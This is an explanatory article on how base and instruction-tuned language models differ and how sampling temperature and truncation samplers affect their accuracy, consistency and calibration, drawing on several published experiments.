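# Base and instruction-tuned language models, and how sampling temperature changes their outputs and reliability

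## What base and instruction-tuned models are, and what temperature does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. To produce writing, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. The output therefore depends on the probabilities, which come from training, and on the rule for picking tokens, which anyone running the model can quickly change.

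The two main kinds of language model, grouped by training, are base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to make it follow requests and behave as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on instruction-tuned models. Temperature is the best-known control over how tokens are chosen when a model generates text. It is a number that determines how closely the text keeps to the most probable tokens. Tuning and temperature both affect how reliable the output is, and the effect of one depends a good deal on the other.

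### What a base model does with a question

Training a base model takes no human labelling because the text already contains the correct predictions. After the first hundred tokens of a web page, for example, the correct prediction is token 101. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so the loss is largest when the network gave the actual next token a probability near zero. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

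That objective does not distinguish questions from other text. Given a question, a base model continues the kind of document the question might appear in, and questions often appear in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample in which the prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, continued as if the prompt were one line in a list of search queries, adding four more questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend.

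A base model will often give an answer when the form of the document calls for one. A slide in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and John McCain. GPT-3 likewise gave three numbered answers to three numbered questions about a news article, though the first was wrong. Base models therefore have knowledge they can answer from, but they don't consistently treat the user's words as a request. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) adds that they reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse.

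### Post-training, stage by stage

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the network on them with the same next-token loss as before. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. Modern developers often use millions of examples, many of them generated by other models. They also put each exchange in a chat template, a fixed format with special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A tuned model is in this sense still completing a document, which is now always a conversation with a helpful reply.

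Preference training teaches a model which of two passable replies is better, something that demonstrations of good replies don't show. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods also tend to narrow the range of a model's answers, because they move probability towards whatever raters usually favour.

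The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program compares the answer with the known one or runs the tests, and the model receives a reward if the attempt passes, so the reward doesn't depend on a human rater's preferences. The usual order of these stages took a few years to settle. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces it from the single pipeline of InstructGPT, through the open recipes of 2024 that put DPO and checkable rewards after fine-tuning, to 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central. In some 2026 recipes, developers train many specialist models and merge them into one.

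Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the same prompts. One prompt defined serendipity as events turning out happily by chance and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three new definitions, none quite right, and repeated the instruction to use the word in a sentence after each. InstructGPT restated the definition, then wrote a sentence about a woman new to a city who stumbles on the perfect job. The researchers selected this prompt and four others from a set of fifteen, but they did not select among the completions.

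A recipe prompt shows more clearly that an instruction-tuned model can still continue a text as a base model does. The prompt is a request for a shopping list, followed by cooking instructions that stop before the baking step. GPT-3, the base model, wrote the missing step, which was to bake for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT, the tuned model, wrote the same step first and then the list.

On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, which suggests that careful prompting can supply part of what tuning adds. OpenAI took a similar view when it announced the models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It wrote that tuning, which took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, mainly "unlocks" abilities that the model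 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. That description was fair in 2022 but fits less well now that developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

*Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models for reasoning, uses the usual definition of a base model as one that has had pretraining but no post-training. But many developers now end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter phase on selected, higher-quality data, which is where instructions enter the training data.

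The fullest public record of the practice comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data as well as the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining. The researchers deliberately included two collections of instructions with responses in the midtraining data, one drawn from the fine-tuning set of an earlier assistant model, along with traces of step-by-step reasoning. They removed the chat markers and joined the messages with blank lines, so the conversations read as plain text. They compared candidate mixtures partly by how well the models performed after later fine-tuning. The resulting model is still called Olmo 3 Base.

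Other developers do not publish their training data, so one has to judge their base models by behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often several base models answered a question instead of merely continuing the text. Llama and DeepSeek models did better when the question was in a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 100% of the time without a template. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also reports that these models follow instructions well before any tuning. The most likely explanation is that their pretraining data included a good deal of question-and-answer text, but Alibaba has not released the data needed to check this.

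In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched these to web documents to produce over a billion pairs of instructions and answers. At least 80% of the text of each answer was copied from the source document. They then trained models from scratch only on these pairs. With the same number of training tokens, these models beat conventionally pretrained ones on three benchmarks of response quality. The models are base models by the usual definition, even though almost every question in their training data is followed by an answer.

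Comparing a base model with its tuned version therefore measures the effect of the training after the checkpoint that the developer called "base". That training included nearly all the instruction data GPT-3 ever saw, but only part of what Qwen2.5 or Olmo 3 saw. For these two models, a small difference between the versions may mean that tuning began before the base checkpoint.

### The temperature formula

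Before there are probabilities there are logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, negative ones included. A function called softmax converts them: it takes the exponential of each logit, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything add up to 1. Temperature, written T, enters as a number that divides every logit first:

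p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's distribution unchanged. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across states.

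Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. Halving the temperature doubles the logits before the exponential is taken, and doubling the temperature halves them.

| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
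| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding takes two of the rows to 101%.)

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the three tokens. The ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens is exp((z_a − z_b) / T), which is above 1 at any positive T if a has the higher logit. So if the model gives a wrong token a higher logit than the right one, the wrong token stays more likely at every temperature. In the example, the odds of A over C are about 55 to 1 at the lowest temperature, 7.4 to 1 at the middle one and 2.7 to 1 at the highest. At still higher temperatures they would approach even odds but never reach them.

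The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. At that setting, software picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The formula approaches the same behavior as T shrinks toward zero. Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but real services still return varying text at temperature zero because of small differences in the arithmetic from run to run.

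Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is "X" with probability 0.6 or "Y" with probability 0.4. The most probable continuation after "X" has probability 0.2, while "Y" has only one possible continuation. Greedy decoding chooses "X" and produces a text with probability at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, although the text that starts with "Y" has probability 0.4.

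### The unreliable tail, and how samplers cut it off

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) points out that grammar and sense rule out most of the vocabulary in most contexts, yet the model leaves a little probability on every unacceptable token, and a higher temperature increases it. If ten sensible tokens have a logit of 12 each and 50,000 nonsensical ones have a logit of 0, each nonsensical token has a chance of less than one in a million at T = 1, but together they have 3%. Their combined share is 0.15% at T = 0.8, about 19% at T = 1.2 and over 92% at T = 2.

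Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, identified this "unreliable tail" in GPT-2, a base model that is very small by today's standards. They had it continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, under different rules for choosing tokens. Rules that searched for highly probable text produced loops. In one example, a story about unicorns in the Andes ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 produced gibberish. Lowering the temperature shrank the tail but brought back repetition and reduced variety.

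The remedy was to discard improbable tokens before drawing, using rules called truncation samplers. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every position, since sometimes hundreds of words would do and sometimes only one. They introduced top-p, under the name nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, a later rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With all three rules, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from them. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn is one that could really occur at that position. However,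 a threshold also discards rare words that a person might well have written.

Truncation and temperature interact. When temperature is applied first, as it often is, top-p at 0.9 removes token C from the example at T = 0.5 and T = 1. At T = 2, A and B together have only 81% of the probability, so top-p keeps C. An experiment that reports its temperature but not its top-p therefore omits a setting that affects which tokens can be sampled.

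### Each draw becomes input

These probabilities apply to a single step, but a model takes hundreds or thousands of steps to write an answer. Each token drawn becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next set of probabilities. In the example with 50,000 nonsensical tokens, a combined share of 0.15% gives a 26% chance of drawing at least one of them over 200 tokens, and a share of 3% makes it nearly certain. These figures leave out the effect of a bad draw on later tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that unlikely tokens create a context from which the model has trouble returning to normal prose, so that, as they put it, the model is "confusing itself". They also found that, for almost every phrase they tried, each repetition raised the probability of the next.

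This is why small changes in temperature can have large effects on long outputs, and why the effect depends on the model. For their side-by-side samples, Ouyang and colleagues used T = 1 for InstructGPT but T = 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 "performs poorly at high temperatures". The high temperature they avoided was T = 1, which leaves the base model's distribution unchanged.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

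Calling a model reliable can mean that it answers correctly, gives the same answer when asked again, expresses confidence that matches its accuracy, or behaves acceptably on every run. Temperature affects each of these differently. We can show how with the tokens A, B and C if each now stands for a complete one-word answer.

If A is correct, greedy decoding is right every time, sampling at T = 1 is right 67% of the time, and sampling at T = 2 is right about half the time. If B is correct, greedy decoding is never right, and raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 24% to 31%. How much a low temperature helps accuracy therefore depends on how often the model's most likely answer is correct.

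Repeatability does not measure correctness. Two independent draws agree 77% of the time at T = 0.5, 51% at T = 1 and 39% at T = 2. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer, even when that answer is wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. If we take the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it, the model's confidence in A is 87%, 67% or 51% depending on the temperature, even though the network and the question are the same. At most one of those figures can match how often such answers are right.

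Suppose C is something an operator cannot tolerate, such as a customer's password. At T = 0.5 it has a probability under 2%, so a short test could easily miss it, but over 100 runs there is about an 80% chance that it appears at least once. The operator needs to know about the worst run, which an average over runs hides.

Few experiments measure all four. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) comes close by measuring accuracy, consistency, confidence and compliance separately for three models at four decoding settings, but the last three measures are narrower than their names. Consistency is the spread in overall accuracy between runs, so a model that scored 30% every time by getting different questions right would count as perfectly consistent. Confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which has to be compared with how often the answers are right to assess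 calibration. Compliance is whether the model printed only a number, as instructed, so a model could comply on every run and still be unsafe.

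## Accuracy as temperature rises: arithmetic and exam questions

Grover found that the accuracy of two tuned models held steady up to T = 1 while a base model's fell, and concluded that instruction tuning makes a model robust to rising temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen tuned models and no base models, and six lost a large part of their accuracy between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. These results are compatible because Grover stopped at T = 1 and asked for answers a few digits long, while La Rosa went higher and asked for several hundred tokens of reasoning.

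### One base model and two tuned ones

Grover was studying a different question, whether random sampling harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, while a dense model uses the whole network for every token. The base model, OLMoE-7B, and one of the two tuned models, Mixtral-8x7B, were mixtures of experts. The other tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B, was dense.

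Each model received 240 problems. In half of them it had to track variables (a=3, b=2, c=a+b, d=c+1, what is d?), and in the other half it had to evaluate an expression such as (45−12)×3+7. The prompt instructed the model to output only the final number. Every model answered each problem once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures, with no truncation sampler, for a total of 9,360 answers.

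| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | Replies with only a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (base) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 0–1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (tuned) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (tuned) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% | 57–59% |

Mixtral's accuracy stayed steady as temperature rose, which suggested that the mixture-of-experts design was not the cause, so Grover attributed the difference to instruction tuning. The proposed explanation is that a tuned model puts most of its probability on printing a number and stopping, so sampling changes its output little. A base model spreads its probability over explanations, worked steps and digressions, and these appear more often at higher temperatures.

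The experiment can't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. OLMoE was the only base model and also had the fewest active parameters per token, about 1.3 billion compared with 3.1 billion for Qwen and 13 billion for Mixtral. OLMoE and Mixtral ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, while Qwen ran at full precision. Grover acknowledges all this and suggests adding a dense base model, which would help with the question about architecture. Testing the claim about tuning would require comparing the same network before and after tuning, which the experiment didn't do.

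The scores are also so low that OLMoE's fall from 5.8% to 3.8% means it got about nine problems right instead of fourteen. The grading program took the first whole number in each reply as the answer. It would accept "The answer is 106", but if a model first copied out the expression, the program would take 45 as its answer even if the model then reached 106. OLMoE added explanation to practically every reply, so its score partly depends on how it laid out its answers.

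The tuned models' steady accuracy can't mean that they gave the right answer a high probability, because that accuracy was only 12%. All of Qwen's errors were wrong numbers in the right format. The experiment does indicate that these two tuned models kept to a format about as well at T = 1 as with greedy decoding, and that this base model hardly ever did at any temperature.

### Steady accuracy up to T = 1

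Earlier work had found that tuned models' accuracy was stable in this range. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine such models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and neither did GPT-3.5 on an exam of 1,000 questions. Renze and Guven therefore recommended T = 0 for problem solving, since it makes answers more repeatable without reducing accuracy.

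With 100 questions, a statistical test could easily miss a fall of a few points, and most of the nine models did decline slightly. The test did detect an effect of temperature on GPT-3.5 in two of the ten subject exams, SAT mathematics and analytical reasoning from the Law School Admission Test. Renze and Guven traced the effect to T = 0, where the model tended to get a given question right on all ten attempts or on none. At higher temperatures, it gave a mix of right and wrong answers to more of the questions, but its average accuracy was about the same.

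A test on newer models gave a similar result. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, and measured the share of questions for which a model gave every documented answer. For four models released in 2025 and 2026, switching from T = 1 to T = 0 changed that share by at most 0.46 percentage points over 1,094 questions. But the study's standard settings for three of the four models include top-p and top-k, so the comparison is probably weak evidence about sampling from the full distribution.

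Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 above T = 1. Its accuracy dropped quickly, its text became incoherent, and by about T = 1.6 it got nothing right. Their null result therefore applied only below a certain temperature, and they looked for that limit in only one model. People sometimes quote the result as if temperature had no effect on accuracy.

### Thirteen tuned models above T = 1

La Rosa measured the accuracy of thirteen open-weight tuned models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains harder exam questions with up to ten options each. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a final answer. Model makers and software mostly set default temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so 0.7 and 1.0 represent ordinary use and 1.3 is higher than usual. The table gives accuracy under sampling without truncation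 for the six models whose accuracy fell most and three of the other seven.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, T = 0.7 | MMLU-Pro, T = 1 | MMLU-Pro, T = 1.3 | GSM8K, T = 0.7 | GSM8K, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 33% | 3% | 74% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% | 81% | 72% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 77% | 65% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 87% | 79% |
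| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 43% | 27% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 66% | 58% | 93% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 65% | 60% | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 47% | 47% | 79% | 74% |

The six fragile models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Neither size nor age explains the split. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the thirteen, lost less than a point, while Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 release from the same company, lost 29.

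Each figure comes from 50 questions, each attempted three times, so the smaller differences mean little. Hermes-3 scored 43% at both T = 0.7 and T = 1 when La Rosa ran it again, although the first run showed an 11-point drop. The large falls are much better supported. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost the same amount in different software with unrounded weights. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business because the file is sorted by subject, but a second set drawn from all 14 subjects gave the same pattern for the three models tested on it. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 45% to 1%, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B lost 6 and 7 points.

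Other experiments have found similar differences between models. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), where models propose rules that might explain a set of examples, Ministral-8B got worse above T = 1.1, and its accuracy varied more across prompts and temperatures than any other tested model's. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2 models and GPT-OSS-20B were already producing fewer valid outputs at T = 1.5. It calls them "base" models, meaning only that they had not yet had the paper's own fine-tuning.

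The robust models also fail when the temperature is high enough. La Rosa raised it to 2 for three models. At T = 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had each lost about 40 points on MMLU-Pro, and at T = 2 they got almost nothing right on either set of questions. "Robust" in this experiment therefore means that a model fails only above T = 1.3.

### Text that never reaches an answer

A model can lose accuracy by giving more wrong answers or by giving fewer answers. To separate the two, La Rosa stopped each reply at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and used a program to look for a final answer. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, the share of MMLU-Pro replies that reached the limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models. The share that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell.

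The change was greatest in the Llama models. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro replies that ran to the limit rose from 11% at T = 0.7 to 86% at T = 1.3. One of the replies that ran to the limit at T = 1.3 starts sensibly, proposing the gross profit method for valuing an inventory, but becomes incoherent partway through and ends with strings like "coaching OMAX may PHYS today Enhanced vertices".

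A reply can also reach the limit because it is long-winded. OLMo-3-7B's replies did so on 47% of MMLU-Pro questions even at T = 0.7, which helps explain its low score there. La Rosa therefore had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 replies from four models, without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Of the sixteen cut-off replies from Llama-3.1-8B, it labelled all eight from T = 1.3 as gibberish and all eight from T = 0.7 as coherent but unfinished reasoning. The sample included no replies from the other five fragile models, but it is reasonable to infer from how often they hit the limit that they also produced gibberish.

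On GSM8K, the grading program hides some of this. If it finds no final-answer sentence, it treats the last number in the reply as the answer, and gibberish usually contains a number. A researcher who looked only at the grades would conclude that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

At T = 1.3, only 19 of Llama-3.1-8B's 150 MMLU-Pro replies finished, meaning that they ended with the final-answer sentence the prompt asked for. Of these, 79% were right, the same as with greedy decoding on the same questions. For Hermes-3, 48% of finished replies were right, compared with 64% under greedy decoding on the same questions, so temperature seems to have harmed some of its finished answers too. Wrong answers did not become a larger share of all Hermes-3's replies, partly because far fewer of them finished.

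### How small risks add up over an answer

One very bad draw can spoil everything after it, so the risk grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a chance r of being such a draw, an answer of n tokens has a 1 − (1 − r)^n chance of containing at least one. At T = 0.7, the median reply in La Rosa's experiment was 212 tokens long on GSM8K and 398 on MMLU-Pro. The table compares these lengths with a five-token reply, roughly what Grover asked for.

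| Chance of derailing per token | 5 tokens | 212 tokens | 398 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 19% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 88% | 98% |

The table is an illustration, and nobody measured r in these models. In real text, r varies from one position to the next, and a model sometimes recovers from a strange word. Still, the formula gives roughly the right pattern. With r at 0.4%, it predicts that 57% of answers would be spoiled at the GSM8K length and 80% at the MMLU-Pro length. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B ran to the limit on 51% of GSM8K answers and 86% of MMLU-Pro answers.

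The formula may also explain why the collapse is so sudden. In the earlier example with 50,000 nonsensical tokens, their combined probability rose from 3% at T = 1 to about 19% at T = 1.2. If r grows that steeply, raising the temperature by a few tenths can take a model from spoiling few of its long answers to spoiling most of them. The same increase would barely affect five-token answers. Grover's tuned models might therefore have stayed steady just because their answers were short, regardless of how tuning had changed their probabilities.

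There is some direct evidence that length matters. All three models in the sweep up to T = 2 collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, although the two sets also differ in difficulty. La Rosa also ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, which makes it reason at length before it answers. The model lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, compared with 3 with thinking off. That check used only 25 questions, with a margin of error from 2 to 20 points, but it is reason not to assume that the results carry over to reasoning models, which most leading models now are.

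### Fluent mistakes at a few positions

Raising the temperature can also make an answer wrong while the text stays fluent. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Control the Temperature*, using a word problem about buying sports gear. Partway through its solution, Llama-3.1-8B has to write the price of the cleats. The most probable next token is "20", which leads to the correct total of 115. If sampling picks "30" instead, the model continues fluently with "30 − 20 = 10" and arrives at the wrong total, 105.

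They measured how much damage a single draw can do with a quantity they call sampling risk:

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here x is the text so far, and R(x) is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by greedy decoding from that point and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the model samples one token v and then returns to greedy decoding. If greedy decoding would succeed and the sampled token leads to the right answer 70% of the time, the risk at that position is 0.3.

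Troshin and colleagues took 100 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved by greedy decoding and examined the positions where its most likely token was a whole number. Sampling at some of these positions tended to make the answer wrong, often where the model's probabilities were widely spread. But a wide spread is not a reliable warning, because the probabilities may be split between two equally good ways of starting a sentence rather than between, for example, 20 and 30 as the price of cleats in a problem.

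Selective sampling uses a small classifier, trained on the network's internal activations, to predict which positions are risky. It uses greedy decoding where the predicted risk is high and samples everywhere else. At T = 1 it chose greedy decoding at about 2% of positions on GSM8K and 37% on a harder set of prealgebra problems, so errors seem to depend on few positions in easy arithmetic and on many more in harder problems. Selective sampling gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than min-p on all three sets of mathematics problems, but each model needs its own classifier.

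The study started from problems that greedy decoding had already solved, so sampling could only make the results worse. When the most probable answer is wrong, sampling is the only way to get the right one, so the best temperature can be higher when a user draws many answers and needs only one to be correct.

Troshin and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to wrong steps, while La Rosa attributes it to gibberish, even though both tested Llama-3.1-8B. The difference probably comes from the samplers. The main comparisons in *Control the Temperature* use truncation, which removes most nonsensical tokens but may not remove a plausible wrong one, such as "30" when the model gives it nearly the same probability as "20". La Rosa's figures for the collapse come from plain sampling, where gibberish usually ends the answer before an arithmetic slip can matter.

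### When truncation helps, and the dispute over min-p

Cutting off the tail prevented gibberish in the fragile models, as expected if the gibberish comes from the tail. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3 in La Rosa's experiment, averaged over four levels of weight rounding. The software applied temperature before truncation, except in the row that gives the reverse order. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

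| Sampling rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 7% |
| Top-p (0.95) | 16% |
| Top-k (40) | 27% |
| Top-p (0.95), before temperature | 38% |
| Min-p (0.05) | 40% |
| Top-nσ (n = 1) | 49% |
| Greedy decoding, for comparison | 54% |

Top-p gained least in this case because it keeps more tokens once a higher temperature has flattened the distribution. When the software applied top-p first, it used the original, sharper distribution and removed more of the tail. Top-nσ avoids this problem because temperature scales the logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. A newer rule, described in *Min-k Sampling*, has the same property.

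Truncation gave little or no improvement where temperature had not reduced accuracy. In La Rosa's 96 comparisons on six robust models at T = 0.7 and T = 1, the largest gain over plain sampling was 3.3 points. There were too few questions to rule out a true gain of up to 9 points, but the data give no reason to expect one.

These results help to settle a dispute about min-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule to keep text coherent at high temperatures. In one of its examples, the model completes a sentence about rainbows and the refraction of something. The word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. Min-p at 0.1 removes every token with less than a tenth of that probability, which leaves "light" and "sunlight" and raises the probability of "light" to 81%. On GSM8K at T = 1.5, Mistral 7B got 0% right with plain sampling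 and 18% with min-p. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that people preferred stories written with min-p. The paper was among the highest-rated at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim that min-p is better than other samplers. The account of the human study had omitted the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. Only one of their twelve tests comparing min-p with plain sampling and top-p showed a significant advantage for min-p after correction for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study and maintain that it supports them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led in that study only at high temperatures, where its ratings were below its best at other settings. They also had the min-p paper's adoption figures withdrawn,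 including a count of over 54,000 software repositories that came from a search for the text "min-p". Schaeffer (2026) complains that the conference let the review scores stand.

The critique by Schaeffer and colleagues includes a large accuracy test on GSM8K. They tried four samplers at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and compared the best score each could reach with the same number of settings to choose from. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the rest. This doesn't contradict the original benchmark result, because the two papers made different comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at fixed temperatures, and min-p won by a wide margin at high ones. Schaeffer and colleagues let each sampler use its best temperature, which was often low, where there is little tail to remove. Temperature made a large difference in the original paper too, where Mistral 7B scored 30% with plain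 sampling at T = 0.7 but only 18% at T = 1.5, even with min-p.

For questions with one right answer, min-p is mainly useful to someone who has another reason to use a high temperature, since anyone who only wants accuracy can lower the temperature instead.

### What tuning does and does not buy

Matched pairs of base and tuned models support part of Grover's explanation. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines which numbers models choose when they are free to pick. In every pair, tuning reduced the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, and some tuned models chose the same number practically every time. The favourite number differed from model to model and couldn't be predicted from the base version. Tuning therefore concentrates probability, but not necessarily on a correct answer. Qwen2.5-3B's steady 12% accuracy in arithmetic is consistent with this.

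A model can strongly favour one number over other sensible answers and still leave too much probability on the rest of its vocabulary when the temperature rises.

Hermes-3-8B provides the best evidence that post-training also affects how much accuracy falls as temperature rises. Another developer made it from the same base model as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but used different post-training. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, it lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro, while Meta's version lost 38. The share of its replies that were cut off rose by 38 points, compared with 75 for Meta's version. Since the base model is the same, the difference must come from post-training or chance, and it is rather large for chance. But the comparison has no figure for the base model, so Meta's post-training may have made the model more sensitive to temperature, or both versions may be less sensitive than the base model.

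Schaeffer and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of nine models on GSM8K, so their data could answer this. But they used the data to compare samplers and did not report how the two versions differed as temperature rose.

Until someone makes that comparison, the strongest argument for tuning is that tuned models are much more likely to answer in the requested format. At ordinary temperatures, most of the tuned models tested also kept their accuracy. Tuning does not guarantee this above T = 1, where one version of a base model can lose twice as much accuracy as another, so anyone planning to use a higher temperature needs to test the particular model. The test is easy to run because it needs no answer key. La Rosa found that the fragile models could be identified by counting how many replies ran to the token limit and how many ended with the final-answer sentence that the prompt asked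 for.

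## Confidence that matches accuracy: Apple's test of base and tuned models

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, right or wrong, so one would expect tuned models to be overconfident. The Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested base and tuned versions of open-weight models. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. When 70% of their sampled answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Tuned models were mostly overconfident, and base models were also less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step.

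### Counting answers that mean the same thing

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at T = 1. Four replies are "Canberra", two are "It's Canberra", one is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group with the same meaning. Here it is 70%, because seven replies mean Canberra, even though the most common string makes up only 40% of the replies. The model's answer counts as right because Canberra is the capital. If seven replies had named Sydney, the confidence would still be 70%, but the answer would count as wrong.

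One question can't show whether 70% was the right level of confidence, so the test compares confidence with accuracy over many questions.

Semantic entropy is a related measure that uses all the groups instead of only the largest:

H = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of answers in group c. The ten answers above have an entropy of 0.80. It would be 0 if they all agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Entropy measures how much the answers vary, but it isn't a probability, so we can't compare it directly with accuracy.

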